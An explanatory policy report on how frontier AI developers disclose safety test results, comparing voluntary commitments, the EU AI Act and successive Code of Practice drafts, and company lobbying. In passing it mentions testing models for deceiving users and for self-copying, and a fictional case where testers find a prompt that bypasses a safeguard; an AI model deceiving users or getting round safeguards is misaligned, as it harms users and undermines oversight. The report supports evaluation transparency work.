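# Voluntary or mandatory: public disclosure of how frontier AI models are tested

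## What do AI developers disclose about their tests, and to whom?

Frontier models are among the most generally capable AI models of their time. The companies that build them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, test new models for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping an attacker break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. They also test for unsafe behaviour, such as deceiving users. The companies publish some of their methods and results, usually when they release the model. Disclosure was voluntary at first, but the European Union and California now require some of it by law. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how much more the law should require, and whether the information should go to the public or only to a regulator.

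A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of questions or tasks. Human uplift studies compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with ordinary tools such as internet search. In red teaming, testers act as adversaries and look for ways to misuse the model. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a survey of safety practices, treats red teaming as an alternative to evaluation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, counts red teaming as one type of evaluation, a broader usage that is more convenient.

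Most evaluations also depend on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. A model may refuse a dangerous question that it could answer, or fail a task that it could complete with web search. Testers therefore rewrite prompts, add tools, allow more attempts or train the model further. How much effort they put into this affects the score, sometimes greatly.

### Five layers of disclosure

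Suppose a developer gives a new model 100 hacking exercises. An outsider might learn any of five things about the test:

- that the developer ran it;
- how the developer ran it, including the version of the model, the tools, the number of attempts and the grading;
- the result;
- samples of the exercises and of what the model wrote in response;
- what the developer concluded about the danger, and why.

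A developer can disclose any of these without the others. For example, it can announce that it tested for hacking ability and found no serious risk, but leave out everything that would let a reader check the claim.

Sample test items help because a score doesn't show how hard the exercises were or how closely they resembled a real attack. McCaslin and colleagues ask for at least one item with its answer, and they let developers black out the dangerous parts as long as a reader can still judge the difficulty. They also ask developers to state which scores would count for or against a dangerous ability, and whether they set those thresholds before the test. In their example, human novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, since the test is easier than the real work. A score above 60% shows rather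 little, and the developer needs to test further. A reader who knows only that the model scored 65% could easily mistake that for proof of danger or for a comfortable safety margin.

A developer could fully disclose all five layers of a test and the test could still be poor. The STREAM standard sets criteria for the report, not the evaluation behind it, and McCaslin and colleagues say that a developer could meet them with badly flawed tests. But an outside expert could then use the report to find the flaws.

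### Why the number of attempts matters

Method is the layer that readers most easily overlook, and a little arithmetic shows what they lose. Say that the model solves one of the hacking exercises in 20% of single attempts. It fails a single attempt with probability 0.8. If attempts are independent, it fails five in a row with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the probability of at least one success in five is

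1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

The developer could truthfully report 20% or 67% for the same model and exercise, depending on how many attempts it counts. The higher figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can see at once whether an attempt worked and can try again without penalty. The 20% figure is more relevant if the first failure would set off an alarm. Readers can learn little about either situation from a score reported without the number of attempts.

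Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that lacks the knowledge an exercise requires will tend to fail for the same reason every time. At the extreme, an average of 20% over the 100 exercises might mean that the model always solves 20 of them and never solves the other 80, in which case five attempts also yield 20%. A reader who has only the single-attempt average therefore cannot work out the five-attempt figure, so the developer has to measure and report it.

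Other test settings also affect scores. McCaslin and colleagues include a table of made-up results to show what good reporting looks like. In it, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with extra scaffolding, which is software that organises the model's work into steps. It reaches 63.7% when it also has longer time limits and the best of five answers is counted. In a real example they give, OpenAI tested its o3 model on ProtocolQA, a published set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures, but changed the format to open-ended answers. This made the test harder and more realistic, but anyone unaware of the change could not properly compare the score with earlier ones.

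### The documents

Developers report on their tests in several kinds of document with overlapping names. The oldest is the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model should come with a record of one to two pages. They were concerned about bias. Commercial face recognition systems had made far more errors on some groups of people than on others, and the errors were discovered only after the systems were in use. The proposed card has nine sections, which include the model's intended use, the data used to evaluate it, and results broken down by group, such as age, sex or skin type. The two worked examples describe a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects abusive comments. Mitchell and colleagues intended the cards for readers ranging from software developers choosing a model to policymakers and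 people harmed by one. They stated that they did not expect companies to reveal trade secrets.

A short table can describe how well a smile detector does its one job, but frontier models do many different tasks. *EvalCards* (2025), a later proposal for standard reporting, notes that the original guidance predates general-purpose models and has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations. To cover safety, developers began publishing system cards, longer documents that report on safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI published one of the first for a frontier model with GPT-4 in March 2023. In a statement for the UK summit later that year, OpenAI said that outside testers had examined GPT-4 before release for cyber risk, risks from tool use, the ability to copy itself, and help with nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons.

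Companies use the labels "model card" and "system card" loosely. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) treats both as names for the public account of a developer's safety testing, and uses "model report" for both. In EU usage, a Model Report is a different document. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 give this detailed risk report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. According to the text of the Code in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, it contains all relevant test results, the methods, at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation and a justification for going ahead.

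A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which risks a developer tests for and what the developer will do at each level of risk. The UK government described the main elements in 2023 as thresholds fixed in advance, safeguards tied to each threshold, and preparations to pause if a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). A reader needs the framework to interpret a test result, and the card to see whether the developer applied the framework to a particular model.

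Some companies also answer standard questionnaires. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes in general terms how it looks for risks before releasing a model. Such answers cover a company's practices across its models, so they can supplement a system card but not replace it.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Two sets of public promises turned these practices into something like a norm. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the eight voluntary commitments that OpenAI and other leading developers made at the White House in July 2023. The sixth was to publish a report with every significant new model, which should cover the safety evaluations conducted, important limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The developers promised to report on dangerous capabilities only to the extent that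 publication was responsible.

The initial July text covered only models more powerful overall than anything then on the market (it named GPT-4 and Claude 2, among others), so a company slightly behind the leaders could release its best model without having to publish a report. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September version, applied instead to any model stronger than the company's own best. Both versions commit the companies to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in these reports, but neither specifies how detailed that account must be or mentions sample outputs or the number of attempts. A developer could therefore describe its procedures in general terms and publish its scores without disclosing whether a score of 20% came from one attempt or five.

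The second set of commitments came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai, agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out the terms. The signatories would define thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they had chosen them and, in extreme cases, not release a model. They also promised to tell the public how they were doing this, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit for society. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined shortly before the French summit.

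None of this was law, and under the White House text the companies intended their promises to last only until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor had requested, found that the industry had not settled on transparency norms by itself. It recommended a policy of "trust but verify" that starts with requirements to publish and adds independent checks. It took no position on any particular bill.

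### Voluntary or mandatory, public or confidential

Arguments about disclosure often confuse whether a law requires it with who receives the information, which may be everyone or only a regulator, a customer or an outside assessor. Some mandatory disclosure is public and some is private, and the same is true of voluntary disclosure. A law can require a company to tell a regulator everything without informing the public, and a company can publish a great deal that no law requires.

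| | Public | Confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | A system card that a developer publishes in line with the White House commitments | Details too sensitive to publish, which the Seoul signatories said they should share with home governments and other trusted actors |
| Mandatory | The summary of catastrophic-risk assessments that California's law requires large developers to publish with a new frontier model | The description of evaluations and results that developers must supply to the AI Office on request, under the EU's AI Act, for the most capable models |

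A person can consistently oppose compulsory publication and favour compulsory reporting to a regulator. The UK government reasoned that summary results of tests for dangerous abilities may be suitable for the public, while a detailed account of how testers drew those abilities out could serve as instructions for misuse. It also suggested that regulators could share commercially sensitive information with the industry in aggregated or anonymised form. McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer leave hazardous details out of its public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and include in the report a statement from that body about what it saw.

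The distinction between voluntary and mandatory is also unclear. No developer has to sign the Code of Practice, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the duties in the AI Act bind signatories and non-signatories alike, and that a company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance by other means. The Code only recommends that developers release their technical documentation to the public, so a signatory that declines has broken no commitment.

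Some disclosure duties are conditional, falling between encouragement and a firm duty, and their effect depends on how the condition is worded. The Seoul signatories promised to be open unless openness would do disproportionate harm, so a company needs a reason to withhold information. The Code of Practice instead requires a reason to publish, since its signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the AI Act associates with the most capable models. A developer that sees no such need can publish nothing and still claim to have kept its commitment.

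## What did successive EU texts require developers to publish?

The condition on publication entered the Code of Practice midway through drafting. An earlier draft committed every signatory to publish its safety framework and an account of each model's risks, but let signatories black out sensitive passages. The AI Act, which the Code helps developers follow, does not require them to publish either document.

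### Who receives test results under the AI Act

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Article 53 sets duties for companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, and Article 55 adds more for models with systemic risk. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who drafted the Code's safety rules said they assumed the extra duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

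The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* quotes the AI Act's main documentation articles. Article 53(1)(a) requires developers to keep technical documentation that covers the model's testing process and evaluation results, and to give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which for a model with systemic risk include a detailed description of the evaluation methods and results and of any adversarial testing.

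Article 53(1)(b) requires developers to give downstream providers enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. The Act's downstream providers are companies that build products on someone else's model, such as a bank that uses one to run a customer chatbot. Annex XII sets the minimum, which doesn't include test results, so the bank might learn that the model is unreliable at some task without seeing its scores. In line with the annex, the second draft's table of required documents assigns "all tests and test results" to the authorities and leaves the column for downstream providers blank.

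Article 55 requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the AI Office. It does not require them to publish anything, and Article 78 requires the authorities to keep the information they receive confidential.

Article 53(1)(d) requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used to train the model, following a template from the AI Office. The Act does not require them to publish a similar summary of test results.

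The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 would have required developers of "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models, to register them in a public EU database. Each entry was to describe the model's performance on benchmarks and the results of relevant internal and external testing. The negotiators kept a public database for high-risk AI systems but left general-purpose models out of it, and put their test results in documentation for authorities instead. All that remains of the proposed register is the Commission's public list of models with systemic risk.

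### Four versions of one commitment

The Act left the detail to a code of practice. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that, under Article 56, the Code sets out how developers can meet Articles 53 and 55. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) dates the first draft to 14 November 2024. The Commission published the second on 19 December, the third followed in March 2025, and the final text came out on 10 July.

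The first version asked developers to publish Model Reports, according to the drafters' explanation of why they were changing it. Developers had told them that this was too great a burden and went beyond the Act. In response, the drafters began loosening the commitment before the second draft appeared. They allowed signatories to black out sensitive commercial information where society would gain little from seeing it, and clarified that a model card or system card could replace a summarised or redacted Model Report.

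Even so, Commitment 21 of the second draft committed every signatory to publishing at least its framework and its Model Reports "or similar documents", which included model cards and system cards. The purpose was to help the public and outside researchers understand and reduce systemic risks while the science of assessing them was still young. Signatories could redact information if publishing it would substantially increase risk, for example by weakening a safeguard, or would expose sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree. The Seoul commitments allowed much the same two exceptions, and Commitment 21 added little for developers that had signed them.

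The second draft also proposed deadlines as "potential key performance indicators" for judging whether a signatory had kept a commitment. Signatories would publish an updated framework within 15 working days of sending it to the AI Office. They would publish a Model Report and a summary of it within five days of the model's release in the EU. The indicators list the report and the summary separately, so it is unclear whether a system card alone would have met all of them. The drafters called the indicators preliminary and asked for comments.

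The drafters noted that developers typically publish a model or system card with a model of this kind. For those developers, Commitment 21 would mainly have made an existing practice a formal commitment with a deadline. The draft gave cards describing risk assessment results and safeguards as an example of a suitable summary, but it set no standard for how much a card should disclose about method.

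The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) introduced the condition in Commitment II.16, under which signatories would publish information relevant to the public understanding of systemic risks "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". The draft dropped the words "at a minimum" and the commitment's mention of frameworks, Model Reports and cards. It left the extent and conditions of publication to a more detailed measure, II.16.1. It also lost the deadlines, because the drafters removed every performance indicator from the Code.

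The final Code moves publication from a commitment of its own to Measure 10.2, the second half of a commitment on "additional documentation". Under this measure, signatories publish summarised versions of their frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". Necessity therefore determines both whether a developer publishes and how much. The measure sets no deadline for publication.

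The final Code is stronger than the third draft in some respects. It names the documents that signatories must summarise, which Commitment II.16 did not, and requires a Model Report summary to include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The condition for requiring publication is also slightly easier to meet. In the third draft, publication had to help with both assessment and mitigation, but in the final Code it only has to help with one of them.

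The rule on redactions changed less noticeably. In the second draft, a developer that wanted to redact commercial information had to weigh its own interest against society's. Measure 10.2 allows removals "to protect sensitive commercial information" and does not mention weighing the two. A developer could rely on that wording to leave out an elicitation technique it regards as a trade secret, even if readers needed that information to interpret the score.

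Measure 10.2 also exempts a developer from publishing a summary of the Model Report for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model, and from publishing a summary of its framework if all its models qualify. The third draft had used a similar test to decide when a model could go on sale without an independent assessment. Under that test, the new model had to score no higher than the old one on benchmarks of relevant capabilities and risks and have no additional capabilities, and the developer had to foresee no new way in which the model could cause large-scale harm.

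The exemption is defensible, since near-identical reports on minor variants would help nobody. But the developer makes the comparison, and under the final Code's glossary it may use private information to do so. Outsiders might then be unable to check the judgement that excused the developer from publishing. The drafters had warned of a related problem in the third draft, which let developers reuse parts of an earlier model's risk analysis. They said that too broad a definition of "similar models" could open a big loophole.

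What developers must publish therefore depends largely on what "necessary" means, and the final Code neither defines the word nor names who decides. The developer will decide first. On a narrow reading, publication is seldom necessary, because the AI Office receives the Model Report and can assess the risks itself. On a wider reading, it is often necessary, because outside researchers can find the flaws in a test only if they know how the developer ran it. One recital, a statement of principle that precedes the commitments, slightly supports the wider reading, because it has signatories interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. But a developer could still argue that confidential reporting achieves that aim.

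### One model under three texts

Suppose a signatory releases Kestrel, a fictional model with systemic risk. The developer tested it on 100 hacking exercises, and it solved 20% on the first attempt and 48% within five attempts. The developer's framework requires stronger safeguards at 50% within five attempts. The testers also found a prompt that bypasses one of Kestrel's existing safeguards. The public would receive the following information about the tests.

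| | If the developer judges publication necessary | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft | The framework, and either a redacted Model Report or a similar document such as a system card | The same, because necessity plays no part |
| Third draft | Information relevant to the public understanding of Kestrel's systemic risks | Nothing |
| Final Code | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, with high-level results and safeguards | Nothing |

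The second draft, the strictest of the three texts, would not have guaranteed that readers saw the more worrying 48% figure, because it let the developer choose which document to publish. A developer that published the Model Report could redact the wording that defeats the safeguard, since printing it would help attackers. It would have more trouble justifying the removal of the 48% figure, which reveals no technique and probably no trade secret. A developer that published a system card instead could report the 20% figure and omit the 48%, because Commitment 21 has no rule about the number of attempts.

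The third draft's commitment is less specific. A developer that accepted the need to publish might release both scores, or only a paragraph on how it manages the risk of cyberattacks. Either could count as information relevant to public understanding.

Under the final Code, a high-level description could be a single sentence stating that Kestrel remained below the developer's threshold for serious hacking ability. That sentence would be true, but it would omit that Kestrel came within two percentage points of the threshold, a gap that a little more elicitation could easily close.

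Suppose the developer follows Kestrel with a smaller, cheaper version that scores lower on every test and has no new abilities. Under the second draft, the developer would publish another report or card, with a target of five days. Under the final Code, it could probably treat the smaller model as similarly safe or safer and publish nothing about it, even if it had published a summary for Kestrel.

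In each version, developers send the AI Office the Model Report and supply further documentation when it asks. The third draft let a developer deliver the unredacted report through a publicly accessible link, so a company could have given it to the regulator and the public at the same time.

### The documentation form has no column for the public

The Code's Transparency chapter covers general-purpose models more widely, including many that pose no systemic risk, and its provisions on publication were weak from the start. In November 2024 the EU AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), a survey about the first draft, listed 15 topics on which developers might hold information, including the testing process. It asked developers which of these they would prefer the Code not to encourage them to publish, and the question did not mention a duty to publish.

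The wording hardly changed after that. In the second draft, the third draft and the final text, signatories are "encouraged to consider" whether they can disclose their documentation to the public, in whole or in part. The final chapter firmly requires them to publish only contact information, so that the AI Office and downstream providers know where to send requests. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that took part in the drafting, had objected to the same arrangement in the third draft, complaining that developers had to disclose only "contact details".

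The third draft added a standard Model Documentation Form. The European Commission's March 2025 version has fields for the model's size, intended uses, training data, computing power and energy use, many with a recommended length of 20 to 300 words. Three columns beside the fields show whether the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers may receive each answer, and there is no column for the public. A button at the end produces a shorter copy with only the answers meant for downstream providers.

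Developers would give downstream providers their share of the information without waiting for a request. The authorities would have to ask, state the legal basis and purpose, and request only items strictly necessary for their work at the time. The final text, the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), relaxes this slightly for the AI Office, which can request whatever is "necessary" for its tasks. It also gives developers no more than 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances, to answer a downstream provider that needs additional information.

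Test information took up less of the Transparency chapter with each version. The second draft's table called for a description of all tests and their results for every general-purpose model it covered. In the third draft's form, the fields for evaluation and adversarial testing applied only to models with systemic risk, and only to details not already in the Model Report. The evaluation field covered criteria, metrics, results and the method for identifying limitations, which is close to what an outside expert would want.

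The final Code moves this material to its safety chapter. Under Measure 10.1, developers keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including results and strategies, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market and give it to the AI Office on request.

### Sharing methods with other testers

A developer can also share its testing methods without publishing any particular model's results. Other developers could then run better tests, and outside assessors could judge whether a company's methods were up to date. The drafts covered such sharing in a separate measure, which the drafters narrowed over the same months.

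In the second draft, Measure 10.8 committed signatories to making the best current practices for gathering evidence about risk "widely accessible to relevant actors in the AI ecosystem". Signatories would also try to make evaluation tools available, especially to other developers and outside evaluators. Under the proposed targets, a large developer would share guidance on best practice with ten relevant parties and three new evaluation tools, each with at least five other developers or evaluators. Sharing test data was optional. Signatories could hold back data that might help someone misuse a model, or questions that would lose their value if they leaked into a future model's training data.

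Measure II.4.10 of the European Commission's third draft kept the duty for large developers to share tools and best practices, but only "when necessary to effectively assess or mitigate systemic risk" from their own models. Commitment II.16 also made publication conditional on necessity. The drafters justified the duty to share by pointing out that AI models interact, so one developer's model can set off failures in another's. This reason is narrower than the general benefit of better testing, and a developer whose model rarely interacts with other models could argue that it had little to share.

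The drafters also dropped the numerical targets because they thought developers could game them and that they might create perverse incentives. A company could meet a target of three tools by releasing three trivial ones. If the AI Office had not yet set up a channel for sharing, large developers would still, where necessary, arrange one themselves, for example by releasing source code or using a secure mechanism run by an industry body. Small companies only had to make their best efforts to use what others shared.

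The final Code keeps the idea of shared evaluation methods in a recital, but none of the safety chapter's ten commitments is about sharing methods. In the recital, signatories "recognise the advantages of collaborative efficiency", and the examples given are shared evaluation methods and infrastructure. The recital adds that cooperation may involve agreements to exchange information about risk.

Later texts also changed how developers can show that a test is reproducible, meaning that others can repeat it and get consistent results. In the second draft, the evidence could include reproductions by other parties, enabled by the secure release of some test data, with a suggested target of 50% for evaluations relevant to the highest level of risk. The third draft and the final Code still count outside reproductions as evidence, but in their examples developers release data and code to the AI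 Office. Developers can therefore support a claim of reproducibility without giving other researchers what they need to repeat the test.

### Why "from mandatory to voluntary" is a simplification

No version of the Code would have bound a developer that chose not to sign, so this history is not one of a mandatory duty to publish becoming voluntary. *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* records that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing by 30 July 2025, while Meta refused. Meta would have been just as free to refuse the second draft, including Commitment 21.

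No developer lost an existing duty. The second draft never took effect, and the drafters had warned that even unchanged passages might not be kept. They made an unconditional commitment in the optional code conditional. The Act's publication requirements did not change.

The change could still have large practical effects. Companies that sign the text don't have to demonstrate compliance with the Act by other means, so they have good reason to sign and follow it. If Commitment 21 had stayed in the text and the same five companies had signed, most of the leading Western developers would have been committed to publishing a framework and at least a system card for every new model with systemic risk. But the five might not all have signed that version, since developers had already objected to its predecessor.

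## Why did the EU drafters weaken the commitment to publish?

The drafters gave two different explanations, three months apart. In a note to the European Commission's second draft, they cited developers' complaint that publishing Model Reports was "overly burdensome" and went beyond the AI Act. In the third draft, they wrote that publishing frameworks and Model Reports was already "a common practice in the industry" and that they had made publication conditional "to better align with the AI Act". The second explanation did not mention burden or developers.

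If most of the companies concerned were already publishing, burden is a poor reason to make publication conditional, so the remaining explanation is the legal one.

The second draft contained a sign of legal difficulty. Commitments 18, 19 and 20 each cite the articles of the Act they relate to, but Commitment 21, on public transparency, cites none. In the third draft, the drafters added both a legal basis, Articles 55(1)(b) and 56(2)(d), and the condition.

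### What a code of practice can require

A developer can use an approved code to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55, but the code cannot create new legal duties.

This limit matters even though signing is optional, because a signature has legal consequences. The Commission has announced it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it can take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. It can also give a code "general validity" throughout the EU, which might leave developers no other way to show compliance. If the Code contained a duty to publish that the Act lacks, the Commission could enforce a rule that the EU's legislators never passed.

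The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content but has no such requirement for test results. Lawyers often infer from this kind of difference that the omission was deliberate. The inference is fairly strong here because the negotiators had dropped Parliament's proposal to register test results publicly.

Article 78 supports the argument less than it seems to. It is good evidence that the legislators expected regulators to keep test results confidential, but it binds only the authorities, so a code can still include a commitment by developers to publish their own results.

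Article 56 requires the AI Office to aim to ensure that codes cover "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. The more natural reading is that a code should not omit any of those obligations, though the phrase might also mean that a code can go further.

The idea of codes apparently came from a paper that the French, German and Italian governments circulated in November 2023. They opposed untested binding rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct and mandatory model cards. The negotiators adopted the codes but left out the mandatory public cards.

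### Publication as a way of reducing risk

A duty to publish therefore has to come from a duty already in the Act. The best candidate is Article 55(1)(b), which requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how. If publication reduces a risk, a code can treat it as a way to mitigate that risk, like a safeguard or a security control.

In Measure II.16.1 of the third draft (March 2025), the drafters accepted that publication could increase public knowledge of the risks, make society more resilient to them, and help detect them earlier. Suppose that tests show a new model to be unusually good at finding one kind of flaw in widely used software. The AI Office can read the result in a confidential report, but it cannot repair the software. The many companies and volunteers who maintain the software can, if somebody tells them what to look for, so a confidential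 report is a poor substitute for publication when the danger is of this kind.

But a duty to publish that is based on reducing risk applies only to the extent that publication reduces risk. This best explains the words "where necessary" in the third draft. The final Code's condition, that publication be necessary "to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", closely follows the language of Article 55(1)(b). Necessity was also part of the drafters' general proportionality test, set out in the second draft, which required every measure to be suitable for its purpose, necessary to achieve it, and not excessively burdensome.

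However, this argument explains only why publication must serve risk reduction, not why each developer should decide, model by model, whether it does. Elsewhere the drafters made that judgement themselves and wrote a firm rule. In the third draft, for example, they used the same Article 55(1)(b) as the basis for what they called a "modest" ban on retaliating against workers who report risks. They added it because the EU's whistleblower directive did not cover developers with fewer than 50 employees. The ban has no "where necessary" clause, even though Article 55 does not mention retaliation.

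Outside assessment is a closer comparison, because developers made the same objection to it, pointing out that the Act lets them choose between internal and external testing. In the third draft, the drafters nevertheless kept the requirement for outside assessment before release, with exceptions for models similar to or derived from safe ones and for developers that could not find a qualified assessor. They could have treated publication the same way, with a general rule and listed exceptions. They could also have named cases in which publication is always necessary, such as when a model scores close to the developer's own danger threshold.

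### The case for restoring the commitment

In July 2025, six organisations and four individual academics and researchers argued in an open letter to the Commission that the Act already supported a duty to publish. They were responding to a Commission presentation on 3 July where, by their account, officials said that the public transparency provisions had no legal basis in the Act. The signatories included the European Writers' Council, SaferAI, The Future Society and the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA). The letter appears on the council's web page *Code of Practice* (2025).

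Some of their legal references are weak. They cited Article 169 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which mentions a right to information, but that article sets an aim for EU consumer policy and does not itself require companies to publish anything. They also relied on Article 95 of the Act, under which codes are to promote public understanding of AI, but this refers to codes of conduct, a separate voluntary instrument used mainly for AI systems that the Act does not class as high-risk. They were right that the Act's general purpose is to promote trustworthy AI, but such a purpose seldom creates a specific duty.

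The signatories had a better argument in Article 56(2)(d), one of the two provisions the drafters had cited. It says that codes should cover the measures and procedures for managing systemic risks, including documentation, in proportion to those risks. Applying the proportionality test, the signatories argued that publication is suitable because outsiders who see a developer's risk analysis can find its flaws, develop further safeguards and prepare defences. They also argued that it is not excessive, because developers must write the documents for the AI Office anyway and would incur only a minor extra cost by releasing them.

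The signatories' argument that publication is necessary depends on how they define the goal. They wrote that AI exposes citizens to severe risks without their consent, and that nothing can replace publication as a way of informing them. That is true if the goal is to inform citizens, but Article 55 aims to assess and mitigate risk, and confidential reporting may be enough for that. To rule this out, the signatories would have to show that outsiders would catch errors or prepare defences that the regulator would not.

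They can hardly show this in advance for a particular model, because nobody knows which outsider will notice a flaw, or what the flaw will be, until the report is out. A developer that decides model by model whether publication is necessary will therefore tend to conclude that it isn't, even if publishing reports as a general practice would prevent a good deal of harm. This is a reason to settle in the Code whether reports must be published, rather than leave the decision to each developer.

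The signatories were ready to compromise. They asked the Commission to return to either the second or the third draft, so they would have accepted the conditional commitment from March. They also suggested that developers could release the documents only on request.

### What the companies asked for

The German parliament's lobby register contains several company papers on the Code. *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a seven-page paper marked confidential, attacks Commitment 21 most directly. It presents itself as the work of general-purpose model providers and refers to "the companies endorsing this letter" without naming them. The Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025) shows that Google Germany filed the paper and had sent it to the federal digital ministry on 25 February 2025.

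The Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) lists two other papers, which Microsoft's German subsidiary sent to the economy ministry on 10 February and 8 April. The February paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, contains a sentence about confidentiality and trade secrets that also appears word for word in the joint paper. The sentence was either copied from one paper into the other or taken from a common draft. Microsoft may therefore have been one of the unnamed companies, but the overlap doesn't prove it.

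The joint paper has only a few lines on Commitment 21. The companies wrote that aspects of it were still outside the Act's legal scope and raised confidentiality and security concerns. They acknowledged that the drafters had allowed redactions, but found the practical benefits of some requirements unclear. They asked the drafters to remove any aspect without "tangible safety benefits", but did not say which aspects they meant.

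The companies' detailed complaints mostly concern information for regulators. They objected to the table of documents that developers would keep for the authorities, because testing processes and results were likely to include trade secrets. They argued that a developer should be able to supply "a general statement" about its testing instead of describing every test and result. But Article 53(1)(a) of the Act requires the documentation to include evaluation results, so on this point the companies were asking for less than the Act requires, even though they wanted the Code to stay within it.

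On 17 February, Google sent members of the Bundestag a one-page German paper, *AI Act Code of Practice*, which blurred the difference between disclosure to regulators and disclosure to the public. Google complained that developers would have to publish a sprawling list of information, in conflict with trade secrets and cybersecurity. It also criticised the disclosure of model parameters, training infrastructure, energy use and training data. Under the second draft, such technical documentation was for authorities and downstream providers, and signatories did not commit to publishing it. A member of parliament who read only this page could easily have thought that Google would have to reveal its model designs to competitors.

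Both Microsoft and the joint paper also warned that readers would misinterpret figures for which no standard method exists, such as the computing power a model uses when it runs. The concern applies equally to test scores, which can vary greatly with the number of attempts. But readers can interpret a score better if the developer also publishes the method, so for tests the argument favours fuller disclosure. The joint paper proposed broad bands instead of exact figures for parameter counts, computing power and energy use. The companies did not propose bands for test scores. Bands would work badly there, because a band of 40% to 60%, for example, would conceal whether a model had crossed a 50% threshold.

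Some of the companies' security concerns were specific and reasonable. They did not want to disclose the locations of data centres or of stored model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But these locations have little to do with a summary of test results. The comparable danger in a public report would be revealing a prompt that defeats a safeguard, but Commitment 21 already allowed developers to redact such details.

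The joint paper objected to the burden of producing so many reports so often, especially as more models passed the Act's computing threshold. Microsoft wrote that six-monthly reports on whether a developer was following its framework would divert safety engineers into producing redundant documents. Both objections concern assessment and internal reporting, which developers would have to do even if they published nothing. Publication adds work because someone has to find and remove hazardous details, but neither the companies nor the organisations behind the open letter estimated how much. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage judged that big companies could mostly meet even the draft's most intensive requirements, though he had other concerns about it.

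The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology think tank, made a more fundamental objection in an earlier consultation. It said model cards help companies that build on a model, but argued that requiring the same detail for the general public would not improve accountability, decisions or trust. It also warned about trade secrets and about capabilities with both civilian and harmful uses. If the think tank was right that the public would not benefit, publication would fail the first step of the proportionality test, however small its drawbacks.

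### Did the lobbying work?

The third draft came out two weeks after Google sent the joint paper to the German ministry. Several of the companies' requests, though not all, match changes in that draft.

| Request in the joint paper | Third draft |
|---|---|
| Remove aspects of public transparency without tangible safety benefits | Publication only where necessary |
| Remove the duty to share testing tools and best practices | Sharing only where necessary, for large developers |
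| Stop documenting how many people use a model | Measure dropped |
| Limit outside evaluators to access through an API, a software interface | API access enough for research after release |
| Make outside assessment before release optional | Still required, with exceptions and a grace period until November 2025 |

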